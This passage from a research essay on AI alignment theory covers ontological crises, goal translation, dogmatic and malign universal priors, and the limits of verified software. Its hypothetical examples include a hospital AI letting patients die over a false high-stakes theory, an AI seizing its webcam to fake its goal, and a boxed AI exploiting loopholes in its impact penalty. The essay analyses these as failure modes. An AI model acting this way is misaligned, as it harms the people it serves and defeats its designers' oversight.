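In the 2013 discussion, a reader called Shmi suggested that an AI's utility function might fail in a similar way and become unbounded, and Yudkowsky asked for an example involving paperclips. A reader called Manfred described an AI that could use radiated power, perhaps to drive rockets or to run the computational equivalent of making paperclips. The more power it has, the more it achieves, without limit. The AI is almost certain that the ultraviolet catastrophe does not happen. But if classical physics were true, a suitable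 device would give it infinite power, and any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. The AI therefore builds an infinite-power computer that it is almost sure will fail.

The example also works with finite numbers. Suppose the AI thinks the chance that classical physics is true is one in 10^30, and that it could use its materials to make 10^20 ordinary paperclips. It also has a design for a computer that would produce 10^60 paperclips if classical physics were true and none otherwise. The expected value of the computer is 10^60 ÷ 10^30 = 10^30 paperclips, ten billion times as many as the AI could make by ordinary means. No design could produce 10^60 paperclips under the true physics, so only the false theory allows an outcome large enough to outweigh such a low probability.

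Another reader asked how this differed from accepting a bet that the AI knows it will lose. Manfred answered that the AI is behaving rationally by its own standards, because it has found the most probable way to get an infinite reward. He added that the behaviour might be surprising in an AI that models the world with one set of physical laws at a time.

The same fault could affect the register. If the AI's ontology allows the number of deaths to be any whole number, a theory can predict 10^16 deaths. If the ontology instead lists living people, each of whom can die only once, no theory can predict more than about 8 billion deaths. If the false theory is 40 bits longer than the true one, the AI sacrifices its patients under the first ontology but treats them under the second, even though the evidence and the theory's probability are the same.

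Designers could put an upper limit on every quantity, but they would need to know what the real limits are. In 1900, for example, designers might have assumed that no bomb could release more energy than the best chemical explosive of the same weight. An AI with that limit in its ontology could not have represented a nuclear bomb, so it would have ignored a real danger.

Shmi's first example was an AI that knows nothing of general relativity and piles up paperclips until they collapse into a black hole. JGWeissman replied that this AI has merely made a wrong prediction, whereas an AI in an ontological crisis would become confused about what a paperclip is. The infinite-power computer is also a case of wrong prediction, because the AI would abandon the project if it became certain that quantum physics was true. But the AI that counts programs as persons could know all of physics and still let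 its patients die.

### When the true theory is missing

An agent that uses Bayes' rule divides all its probability among the theories it can represent. If the true theory is not among them, all of that probability goes to false theories.

Suppose the hospital AI's designers want to keep useless variables out of its world model, so they require every variable to affect at least one other. The register affects nothing, so the AI can no longer represent the truth about it. Without this rule, the true theory would have 99.9 per cent of the probability and the false theories about the register would share the other 0.1 per cent. Now the false theories share all of it, so each becomes a thousand times more probable, provided that they all fit the evidence equally well. A theory that is 30 bits longer than the true one and puts 8 billion lives at stake would have added about 7 expected deaths to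 the AI's calculation. It now adds about 7,400, so the AI lets 1,000 patients die.

Arbital describes a more extreme case, in which designers want an AI to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. They know that matter consists of atoms but have not discovered nuclear or quantum physics. They build AIXI-atomic, a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms. They define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bound to four others, and the AI can count these in any universe it considers.

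AIXI-atomic's designers would want it to conclude from the results of quantum experiments that a carbon atom is really a nucleus containing six protons, surrounded by electrons. It cannot, because none of its hypotheses includes protons. The simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer built of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the AI's webcam. The AI then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside this computer. Its observations put no obvious limit on how much carbon that outer universe contains, so far more diamond could be at stake there than in our universe. Arbital makes no firm prediction about what the AI would actually do.

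An AI that assigns zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one that thinks they are possible but does not care what happens in them. A gap in the ontology can therefore have the same effect as a wrong utility function.

Ordinary AIXI avoids this gap because it considers every computable hypothesis. But its designers have no general way to find the diamonds in an arbitrary program, which makes it hard to say what the goal refers to. They could ask for pictures of diamonds instead, since they know which part of each program's output stands for the webcam image, but the AI might then take control of the webcam and show itself pictures. Restricting the AI to hypotheses that people can read would make the diamonds easier to find, but it risks leaving out the truth.

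Ontology identification is the task of connecting a goal to the right things in the AI's world model. Arbital separates two difficulties. Designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how the AI represents diamonds. An AI that is unsure could ask its programmers, but it would need to find them first, and its definition of a programmer might also depend on the old physics.

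### De Blanc's method for translating a goal

De Blanc proposes a way to carry a utility function from an old ontology to a new one. He assumes that each ontology is a model with a finite number of states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor reading whose probability depends on the new state. The possible actions and readings are the same in both models.

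The method has five steps:

1. Choose a map, φ, that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. Choose a second map that goes from old to new. De Blanc writes this as φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.
2. Test whether the old model can simulate the new one. Take a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction, and repeat for every state and action. Then test whether the new model can simulate the old one.
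3. Check that a state and its translation lead to similar predictions about the sensors, again in both directions.
4. Add up all the differences and adjust the two maps to make the total as small as possible. De Blanc measures each difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and large if one gives a low probability to something the other expects.
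5. Use φ to calculate the utility of each new state. If φ(o|s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state o, the new utility is U₁(s) = Σ φ(o|s) × U₀(o).

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. The agent can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and has the goal of standing at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A simple search program started from random maps between the two corridors and improved them by small changes. In the best result from ten runs, the ends matched the ends, and the second and fourth positions of the new corridor matched the second and third positions of the old one. The new middle position corresponded to the two old middle positions with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end kept a utility of 1 and every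 other position got 0, so the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

The translation would have been less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left. The same map would then give the second position of the new corridor a utility of 1 and the middle position 0.503. If the agent could not reach the second position, it would regard the middle as about half as good, although nobody had specified that value.

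This method offers some protection against a bad translation. Each new utility is an average of old ones, so no new state can be better than the best old state or worse than the worst. Suppose the hospital AI's old ontology covered 10,000 patients, and in its worst state they all died. After translation, no state could count as worse than 10,000 deaths, so the AI could not decide that five million people had died because some programs had ended. But if the new ontology revealed a real danger to five million people, the AI would treat that as no worse than 10,000 deaths too. The map must also give every new state some old value, even if nothing in the old ontology resembles it.

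De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies. It does not cover changes to the agent's sensors, models with different time steps or models with continuous quantities. The search also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change would improve, so the translated goal could depend on where the search began. The method also needs both ontologies at the start, so it could help AIXI-atomic reinterpret diamond only if someone supplied a quantum ontology.

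### Later work on translation

People seem to manage such changes without a general method. According to *Ontological crisis in humans*, we have little idea how to translate our utility functions into a new model of the world. People mostly keep their old ontology and values, and use the new physics only to make predictions. For example, a doctor can use a scanner that depends on quantum physics and still think of the patient as a person.

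In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept in one model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. For example, Alice might explain a series of die rolls by the die's bias, while Bob uses some other variable.

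Their answer depends on two properties. A latent mediates between observations if, once its value is known, one observation gives no further information about another. A die's bias mediates between its rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the last one. A latent is redundant if each observation is enough to determine it. The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph, since any patch of the bicycle shows it. A natural latent has both properties. An example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, because distant parts of the gas have the same temperature and are otherwise independent.

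Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates between the observations determines any latent that is redundant across them, because everything the observations have in common must pass through the mediating latent. So if Alice's concept is a natural latent, Bob's latents are guaranteed to contain the information needed to work it out, provided that they mediate between the same observations. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that if Alice's latent mediates and she wants this guarantee for every mediating latent Bob might use, hers must be natural. Bob could use the first observation itself as his latent, or the second, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from either. The results still hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately true.

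A hospital could use the first result to look for the concept of being alive in an AI's hidden variables. A doctor can usually tell whether a patient is alive from either the heartbeat or the breathing, so being alive is approximately redundant across the two. If the hidden variables account for everything that heartbeat and breathing have in common, they must contain nearly all the information about whether the patient is alive. This guarantee is stronger than that of de Blanc's method, and it does not require a search for the best map between two whole ontologies. But a program has no heartbeat or breathing, so the theorem does not determine whether ending a program is a death. The theorem also does not remove the false theory about the register, which can predict the deaths of real people in the same sense of death that the doctor uses.

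*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) proposes a more modest aim for translation. Its alignment map, Φ, turns one subject's representation of a situation into a form that another subject's world model can process, even if the two disagree about meaning or value. An AI with such a map could work with its designers' idea of a person while keeping its own, which might help the designers notice that it was counting programs as patients. The paper acknowledges that the map cannot align values by itself, and adds institutional constraints and an assessment of how harmful different errors would be.

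Armstrong later called the problems that arise when an agent moves between models "model splintering". In slides on the subject, he set out requirements for a framework that could express theories as different as Aristotelian physics and quantum mechanics, and describe the transitions between them in a way that people can understand. A working framework would reduce the risk that designers leave out the true theory merely because they cannot state a goal in its terms.

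### The 2013 exchange on new physics

Armstrong's interest in the subject went back to *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, which describes an AI in a sealed box that writes a program for a second AI. After 30 minutes, the second AI has a 50% chance of receiving the program. After an hour, an antimatter bomb destroys everything in the box. The first AI gets a utility of 1 if the second makes at least one paperclip, minus a penalty for changing the future. The penalty is the difference between the futures the first AI predicts with and without the second AI running. If the second AI makes a paperclip and does nothing else, there is almost no penalty and the first AI gets almost the full utility. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) also aimed for an AI that would leave most of the world alone even if it had a dangerous goal.

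The penalty covers only what happens after the explosion, a region of space and time that Armstrong defined using general relativity. Shmi objected that the AI would exploit any difference between what the utility and the penalty cover, perhaps by building a wormhole. Armstrong conceded that his design would fail if the AI could break the laws of physics as people understand them, but thought this was true of every design, including a friendly AI. Another reader, Larks, thought it very likely that an AI would become unfriendly because its designers had given the true physics a negligible probability. By contrast, he said, nobody took seriously the possibility that basic arithmetic is inconsistent.

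Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong that he himself would not hurt people if he discovered he could violate the laws of physics, and asked why a friendly AI should. Armstrong said he was more worried about definitions, and asked what would happen when an AI found that its definition of a human was flawed.

One participant argued that the definition should be computational. If the AI discovered new physics, it might find new physical processes that carry out the same computation, but it would have no reason to be confused about what a human is. People don't think of their goals as arrangements of particles, so an AI's goals should also use a higher level of abstraction. Yudkowsky called this the obvious way to approach ontological crises.

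This reply blocks one way the goal's terms can change meaning. If being a person depends on a pattern of computation, discovering that protons contain quarks doesn't change who is alive. But designers still have to specify the pattern correctly, and the AI that mistakes five million programs for persons already uses a computational definition. The reply doesn't address impossible quantities and may make them worse, since a definition that accepts any hardware would count people running on an infinite-power computer. It could help with a missing truth, because designers would no longer need to restrict the AI to one kind of physics to state its goal. They would then need a world model that connects several levels, as when an engineer thinks about wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. According to Arbital, nobody had yet proposed a formal theory for assigning probabilities in such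 a model, even with unlimited computing power.

Armstrong suggested making values less formal instead. He argued that human altruism, which came from evolution and culture, would survive a change in the laws of physics even though nobody has a full theory of it. Yudkowsky replied that evolution was a poor model because it selected for reproduction but produced people who have many drives and do not try to maximise their number of descendants. Armstrong accepted this, but still thought that designers who did not understand friendliness would have a better chance with a learning system than with a precise definition that was wrong. His suggestion might make a goal less likely to change meaning when one part of its definition fails, but it would not stop a system with sensible values from betting on infinite power.

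Shmi then asked whether a proof of friendliness would become worthless if its mathematics did not match the physics. Yudkowsky answered that an invalid proof does not make the AI unfriendly. He said the danger depends on whether some intelligent process is searching for a way to exploit the flaw, and a friendly AI does not want to stop being friendly. This is a good answer to the fear that an AI will use new physics to escape from its own goals. It applies less well to the AI in Armstrong's box, which has more reason to exploit a flaw because its penalty restrains it from doing things that would increase its utility.

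But Yudkowsky's answer doesn't block any of the three routes to a high-stakes theory. He told Shmi that how an AI carries its goals into a new ontology was a separate set of issues. When Armstrong worried that a maximiser whose goals had shifted slightly might eliminate humanity, Yudkowsky agreed that the problem affected every AI and was very hard to avoid. The AI that builds an infinite-power computer does so without trying to break its safeguards. Its search for the action with the highest expected value leads it to where its ontology exaggerates the stakes most. AIXI-atomic tries to make diamonds in an imaginary outer universe because its ontology contains no hypothesis that describes the real one, not because it is looking for a loophole.

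## Why evidence may not remove the dangerous hypothesis

A high-stakes theory would do little harm if the AI soon found out it was false. This is the strongest reply to the worry, and Yudkowsky gave a version of it in a conversation MIRI published in October 2013. Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, had asked how often a change of circumstances would spoil an AI's model of the world without also crippling the AI. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that can update its beliefs by Bayes' rule will correct any drastic error in its world model, and that an AI that can't "ends up as scrap".

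### Where reality bites back

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that thinks things fall upward, and another that updates in the opposite direction to Bayes' rule because a cosmic ray flipped a bit. An AI with such a fault would either notice it or stop working, because its predictions would keep failing. With beliefs, he said, "reality bites back". But if an error changes a tenth of the utility function, the AI cannot use the other nine tenths to detect it, because no observation contradicts a value.

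Yudkowsky doubted that the AI in Amodei's example, which came from a virtual world and had unnoticed hard-coded assumptions, could end the world. Amodei replied that this was his point, since a large fraction of the AIs that might otherwise be dangerous could fail first because of such a mistake. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but said that it could work without being safe.

Both men were thinking of errors that make an AI generally incompetent. The hospital AI's error is much narrower. It predicts admissions and schedules operations as well as an AI without the error, and is wrong only in giving some weight to a claim about an event it has never observed. Yudkowsky allowed for "exotic cases" in which a question seems to be about facts but nobody knows how to use evidence to answer it. His example was quantum suicide, the idea that a person whose life depends on a quantum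 event will always find himself alive in some branch of the universe. Evidence can be just as unhelpful for questions about the register, even though it is a much more ordinary object.

Yudkowsky's reply covers false theories that predict observations worse than the true theory does, because Bayes' rule lowers their odds with each such observation. Suppose that, under a false theory, the count already gives the hospital's machines a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in any hour, while under the true theory the chance is almost zero. Every hour without a breakdown multiplies the false theory's odds by 0.9. After 200 such hours, just over eight days, its odds have fallen by a factor of more than a billion. Even if the false theory began only 20 bits behind the true one and put 8 billion lives at stake, it would now add about five millionths of a death to the AI's calculation.

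The false theory about the register predicts nothing unusual until the count passes the mark, so a quiet period before then leaves its odds unchanged, however long it lasts. The AI could learn something by letting the count rise, but it keeps the count low because the theory still has a small probability. Meanwhile, 1,000 patients die, but both theories predicted those deaths, so they are not evidence against either.

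Two theories are observationally equivalent if they make the same predictions about every possible observation. The register theories make the same predictions only while the AI keeps the count low, so an experiment that let the count rise could still distinguish them. A theory that places the deaths in a universe outside ours, as in Pascal's mugging, may be observationally equivalent to the truth. Letting the count rise would not refute that theory, because the AI would never see whether anyone had died.

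### Why good prediction is not enough

Solomonoff induction has a well-earned reputation for learning the truth from almost any starting point. When it predicts a computable sequence of bits that involves no chance, its total number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for the sequence. The choice of programming language matters little. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the reason as an inequality:

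c × M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C × M_U(x)

Here x is any string of bits, M_U(x) and M_V(x) are the probabilities that two universal machines, U and V, assign to it, and c and C are positive constants that do not depend on x. The constants exist because each machine can run the other's programs through a translator. A 100-bit translator makes every program 100 bits longer and lowers its weight by a factor of 2^100. This factor is large, but it does not grow with the amount of data, so enough data will outweigh it.

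A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only what follows from the action it took. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but generally not the rewards of actions it does not take. The hospital AI can therefore learn to predict very accurately what happens when the count is low while learning nothing about what happens when it is high.

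Some philosophers doubt that even a predictor can start from a neutral prior. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes the usual Bayesian view that evidence justifies a conclusion only relative to a prior, and that no prior is universal in that sense. A predictor's dependence on its prior often fades as data accumulates, but an agent that avoids the decisive test can remain dependent on its prior forever.

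### An ideal agent that fears hell

Leike and Hutter proved that this can happen to AIXI itself. They take any policy that a program can compute, however pointless, and construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy for fear of a punishment it never tests. They call this a dogmatic prior. The construction has four steps:

1. Choose a policy, π. For example, π might be to keep a counter below some mark.
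2. Take an ordinary universal mixture, ξ, which is an average of all computable environments weighted by a universal prior.
3. Define a new environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 from then on. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
4. Give ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number.

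The new mixture is still universal, because it gives every computable environment some probability. ν and ξ give the same probability to everything AIXI observes while it follows π, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε and the probability of hell stays at 1/(1 + ε).

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even if departing from π would earn the maximum reward in ξ, its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π has the value that ξ predicts, so it is the only optimal action as long as that value is greater than ε.

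With ε = 0.01, AIXI is 99 per cent sure that departing from π leads to hell, so it values any departure at less than 0.01. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and that π predicts every third bit correctly. AIXI then earns 1/3 per bit on average for as long as it runs, although it could earn 1/2 by guessing at random. It never tries this because it would have to depart from π, so it never finds out that hell does not exist.

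The theorem requires finite sets of actions and possible percepts, and future rewards must be discounted so that their weights have a finite sum. The expected reward from π must also stay above ε. If it falls to ε or below, AIXI may try something else, because it then risks little expected reward. An agent that cares only about its next reward also learns to predict the bits properly, since threats to later rewards don't affect its choices.

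A further exception covers worlds where no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter cite a result about ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always reach any state from any other. If the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes, its behaviour approaches the best possible. This exception does not apply to hell, which the agent cannot leave, or to a hospital, where a mistake can kill a patient.

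The hospital AI acts to avoid a very improbable disaster with enormous stakes, whereas AIXI acts to avoid a probable disaster with limited stakes. In both cases, the agent gives in when the probability of the disaster is greater than the loss from giving in divided by the loss from the disaster. For the register, this threshold is 1,000 divided by 8 billion, or one in eight million. If AIXI can earn 1/3 by obeying and 1 by departing from π, it loses 2/3 by obeying and would lose 1 in hell, so it obeys only if the probability of hell is above 2/3. Bounded rewards thus raise the probability at which an agent gives in to a threat, but they do not make it test the threat.

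Leike and Hutter deliberately constructed the bad prior, and they say that a universal machine that produces it should count as unnatural. It is hard to write a rule that excludes such machines. Rejecting any machine that needs a long translator to run an ordinary machine's programs would not exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs at most 7 extra bits when ε = 0.01. A translator in the other direction has to contain a description of π, which is also short if π is simple. Even if the rule required short translators in both directions, someone would still have to choose the ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter also report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines from the lengths of the translators between them, but failed because the stable distribution he was looking for does not exist.

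Leike's later thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the theorem to cases where the mixture ξ is not itself one of the environments the agent considers. The prior gives every environment a much more heavily weighted twin that behaves the same while the agent follows π but sends the agent to hell if it departs from π. The hospital AI's theories have a similar structure. Any ordinary theory of how the hospital works could have a twin that adds the clause about the register, so the AI could learn a great deal about the hospital without ruling out the clause.

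These results show that Yudkowsky's reply needs an extra premise, though they don't show that a reasonable prior would contain such a threat. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in any computable environment, but this turned out to be false in general because it depends on the prior. Even an AI that updates perfectly and considers the true theory can keep acting on a false one forever.

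### Whether the universal prior is malign

In a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior may be malign even if nobody has rigged it. He thought it might give a lot of weight to hypotheses that predict well until a decisive moment and then mislead whoever relies on them.

Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on utility functions for AIXI, long doubted this argument but came to take it more seriously. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains it with two imaginary universes. In Predictoria, someone uses the universal prior to help make important decisions. Adversaria also has simple laws, and life there evolves into a civilisation that wants to influence other universes. This civilisation runs many simulations of Predictoria, each of which matches the real one until just after an important decision, when the civilisation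 intervenes. If the predictor in Predictoria assigns some probability to being in one of these simulations, it has to account for what the simulators would reward or punish.

Wei Dai, in a reply that Wyeth quotes, explained why a story with so many parts might not need a very long program. The program for the real Predictoria has to contain the laws of physics, the starting conditions and a pointer to where in the universe the observations come from. If both universes have the same laws, the program for a simulation contains those laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation. It need not describe the civilisation or its computers, because they arise when the program runs the laws forward.

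The pointer may even be shorter in Adversaria. Solomonoff induction does not assume that its observations come from a machine that makes predictions. They might come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the true theory needs bits to pick out a sensor attached to a robot. The simulators care only about decision-makers, so a pointer to one of their simulations can omit much of this information. If this made the whole program ten bits shorter, the simulation would start out 1,024 times as probable as the true theory.

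Wyeth compares this to an argument for God that might appeal to someone who thinks the mind is separate from matter. It seems unlikely that I am a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe with me in mind. Someone who sees minds as ordinary parts of the world has less reason to be surprised. The same kind of surprise arises in Solomonoff induction because none of its hypotheses treats the predictor as a program running inside the world it predicts.

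The malign hypothesis would be more dangerous in one respect than the false theory about the register, which is improbable and affects the AI's choice only through its enormous stakes. If a malign hypothesis is shorter than the truth, it could mislead an AI even when the stakes are modest, or when the AI only makes predictions.

### Objections to the malign prior

For Adversaria to succeed, it has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time would take too many bits. Its inhabitants have to care about other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them. They may also have to coordinate with other civilisations that are trying the same thing, or their influences could cancel out. Predictoria also has to be able to work out what the simulators want, which Wyeth thinks would be hard. He guesses that the universal prior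 is probably not malign in practice.

The forum post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises another objection, that the simulators must understand the universal prior well enough to control it, using less computing power than it takes to use the prior. One reply is that such gaps in computing power are common, because different algorithms often solve the same problem with very different efficiency. This shows that a gap is possible, but not that a civilisation in a simple universe could exploit it.

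In the long run, evidence also counts against the hypothesis that simulators will intervene. The hypothesis has to specify when they will do so, and only a few moments have short descriptions. Fewer than 1,024 moments can have descriptions of under ten bits. As more moments pass without an intervention, the remaining ones generally take more bits to specify, and Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody will intervene. Wei Dai pointed out that the simulators could abandon a simulation after intervening and start another from the current state of Predictoria, which would maintain the number of simulations that match the evidence. Wyeth thinks his counting argument still holds, but that the descriptions lengthen so slowly that fear of Adversaria might affect decisions for many years.

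In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader defended a simplified form of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Its total loss, in bits, exceeds that of any efficient predictor it considers by at most the length of that predictor's program. Another reader answered that a malign hypothesis could predict well on average but err at carefully chosen times, or only about actions that the agent was unlikely to take.

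A small calculation supports the second reader. A predictor loses ten bits when it gives a probability of 1/1,024 to something that then happens. If the best program is 500 bits long, the limit allows 50 such errors. That is very few over the lifetime of an AI, but one could be disastrous if the AI was deciding whether to hand over control of a power grid. The limit is measured in bits, so it doesn't reflect how many lives are lost to each error.

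According to a further reply in the same discussion, an agent learns as soon as a hypothesis makes a different prediction from its rival, so it stops believing in a promised reward when the reward does not arrive. A threat can stay credible for longer, because the punishment may follow only from actions that the agent avoids. A false promise can also do lasting damage. One reader imagined an agent that has to do something irreversible, such as giving up all its power, before it can find out whether the reward will come.

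The malign prior is a much more speculative danger than the register, and nobody in the 2025 discussion claimed to have formally proved it. A real AI would also have to approximate Solomonoff induction, and the argument may not apply to approximations.

### Which experiments would be safe

The obvious experiment is to let the count pass the mark once. An expected-value maximiser will consider this, because what it learns could save lives later. Suppose that keeping the count low causes 1,000 deaths every year instead of just once. With k = 20 and 8 billion lives at stake, letting the count rise causes about 7,600 expected deaths. If one test settled the matter, it would save more lives than that within eight years, so an AI that gives future lives full weight and plans more than eight years ahead should run it. This supports the reply that experience corrects beliefs.

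The AI's incentive to test the false theory disappears as the predicted death toll grows. If the theory predicts 10^16 deaths, the test carries an expected toll of 9.5 billion deaths, and its benefits would take 9.5 million years to make up for them. The AI is therefore least willing to test the theories that distort its decisions most. One test might not be enough either, because it would not rule out a theory with a higher mark.

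The AI might test a copy of the machine in a sealed room. But if the false theory implies that any such register kills people, the AI would expect the test to be as dangerous as the original. If the theory concerns only the hospital's own register, the test is safe but provides no evidence about that register. The test helps only if the theory predicts some smaller effect from the copy, such as a rise in temperature or the death of a single mouse.

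Theories that include a mechanism usually predict smaller effects at low counts. For example, if a high count kills people by overloading the power supply, engineers could measure the load at low counts and see whether it was rising. A theory that links the count directly to the deaths predicts no such warning signs. It is also shorter, so a complexity prior gives it more weight even though it is harder to test.

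Evidence from other hospitals can weaken the dangerous theory without adding any risk. Suppose 10,000 hospitals use the same machine, and the count has passed the mark safely in all the others. This rules out the theory that any such register kills people. A theory about this one register is still possible, but specifying the machine may take about 13 extra bits. If the theory started 20 bits behind the truth, those extra bits reduce its expected deaths from 7,600 to less than one, and the AI treats its patients. With 10^16 lives at stake, about 950,000 expected deaths remain, and the patients still die. The evidence also helps less if the AI's language has a short name for its own register, because specifying that register then takes only a few bits.

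Designers could force the AI to explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy for bad priors. An agent that uses it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. The hospital AI would almost always pick a harmless theory and let the count rise. AIXI with ε = 0.01 would act as if there were no hell after about one in every hundred picks, and after one departure from π it would know whether hell was real.

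That knowledge would come too late if hell were real. Thompson sampling ignores the stakes when it chooses a hypothesis, so an AI that gave a 30 per cent probability to a real danger to everyone alive would act as if the danger did not exist about 70 per cent of the time. Leike and Hutter describe a similar difficulty with BayesExp, a method whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever universal prior it starts from. To achieve this, it has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent in an inescapable trap can satisfy it by doing as well as the trap allows.

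The safest time for many of these tests is before the AI has any control. Engineers who are confident that a register is only a counter can run it past the mark themselves and give the AI the result. But they can only test the variables they think to check, and an AI that runs a hospital network has far more than that. It can also form theories about combinations of variables that have never occurred.

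## What a proof of friendliness leaves unchecked

A mathematical proof can cover every case, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody tries, which is why Yudkowsky and his colleagues wanted a proof for an AI that would rewrite itself. But every such proof has the form "if A, then P", where P is the property the designers want and A is a list of assumptions. Suppose engineers prove that a lift never moves while its doors are open, assuming the door sensor works. If the sensor jams, the theorem is still valid but no longer applies to that lift, which may move with its doors open.

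### A theorem that the hospital AI satisfies

For the hospital AI, the designers might choose a property P with three parts:

1. The AI's utility function gives every human life the same value.
2. The AI never changes this utility function when it rewrites its own program.
3. The AI always chooses the action with the highest expected value, using this utility function and its own probabilities.

With k = 20 and 8 billion lives at stake, keeping the count low has the higher expected value, so the AI satisfies all three parts of P while its patients die. Treating them would violate the third part. This can happen even if the proof contains no errors and its assumptions about the AI's program and hardware are all true.

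The designers could ask for a stronger property, such as "the AI never lets patients die unless this saves more people". Whether the AI has this property depends on what the register really does, so the designers cannot derive it from the AI's program alone. They would have to add to A the assumption that no false theory's probability multiplied by its stakes is large enough to reverse one of the AI's decisions. The stronger theorem would then follow, but only because they had assumed that cases like the register do not occur.

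### What the assumptions have to cover

A proof about a real AI in a real hospital needs at least five kinds of assumption. Mathematics can check part of each.

| Assumption | What mathematics can check | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware works | The chip's design carries out its instructions correctly | The chip in the hospital matches the design and has no faults |
| The physics is right | A simplified model follows from more basic laws | The basic laws are true |
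| The prior is sensible | The prior gives a particular theory a particular probability | That probability is reasonable |
| The hypothesis space is large enough | It contains a theory that somebody has written down | It contains the true theory |
| The goal's terms have the intended meaning | The definitions are consistent | The definition of a patient picks out the real patients |

If the AI's prior covers only finitely many theories, a program could search them for any that might reverse a decision. It would find the false theory about the register, but also a theory that a new virus could spread from one ward and kill millions of people, which the designers want the AI to take seriously. Someone who knows about counters and viruses would have to decide which theory to remove. If the AI used a full complexity prior, the search would never finish because there would be infinitely many theories.

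### The record of verified software

Muehlhauser took seL4, a small operating-system core, as a model. Its proofs cover its C code and, on some processors, the binary code that the machine runs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind them. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct, and they leave out about 1,200 lines that start the system up. They also assume that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the core.

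The engineers' proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. They know this is false, because the model leaves out timing, and a program might learn something about a secret from how long an operation takes. The proof is still valid for the channels in the model.

Some of these gaps could close. Other research groups have verified low-level code of the same kind, and the seL4 engineers proved an earlier version of their start-up code correct. But the engineers accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, which must be "validated by other means". They can state these assumptions briefly because an operating-system core deals only with processors, memory and a few devices. The hospital AI's list of assumptions would have to include the probabilities it assigns to theories about almost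 anything that could kill a patient.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked at how often such assumptions fail. They studied three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers keep copies of the same data. Each had a proof that a computer could check. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

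Eleven of the bugs involved the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to an ordinary network and disk. Two were in the specifications, which state what the program is supposed to do, and three were in the verification tools. Nine of the shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang. The researchers spent more than eight months searching but found no mistakes in the protocols themselves, the difficult rules by which the computers coordinate. They found many such mistakes among known bugs in mature systems without proofs. Verification therefore seems to have worked well on the parts it covered, although three prototypes are a small sample.

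One of Verdi's bugs resembles the hospital AI's mistake. If the operating system failed to open a server's saved data file when the server restarted after a crash, perhaps because too many other files were open, the server treated the file as if it did not exist. In a test, the verified part of the program then worked correctly with false information about the disk, and the server answered requests as though nobody had stored anything before the crash.

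In another case, a Verdi server crashed when one of its partners had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that failed came from verified code, but the proof didn't cover its memory use. The fault would never appear while the backlog was small. Since real programs can fail when a count passes some threshold, the hospital AI isn't foolish to consider the possibility, but it is wrong to give weight to a theory on which the failure kills everyone.

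The bug in IronFleet's specification shows how a proof can miss something users care about. The program had a safeguard against carrying out the same request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that, as they understood it, the property they set out to prove did not include this safeguard. Fonseca and colleagues thought most users would expect it. If specialists can disagree about the meaning of a technical term for data consistency, the designers of a friendly AI will find it harder to agree on what "friendly" means.

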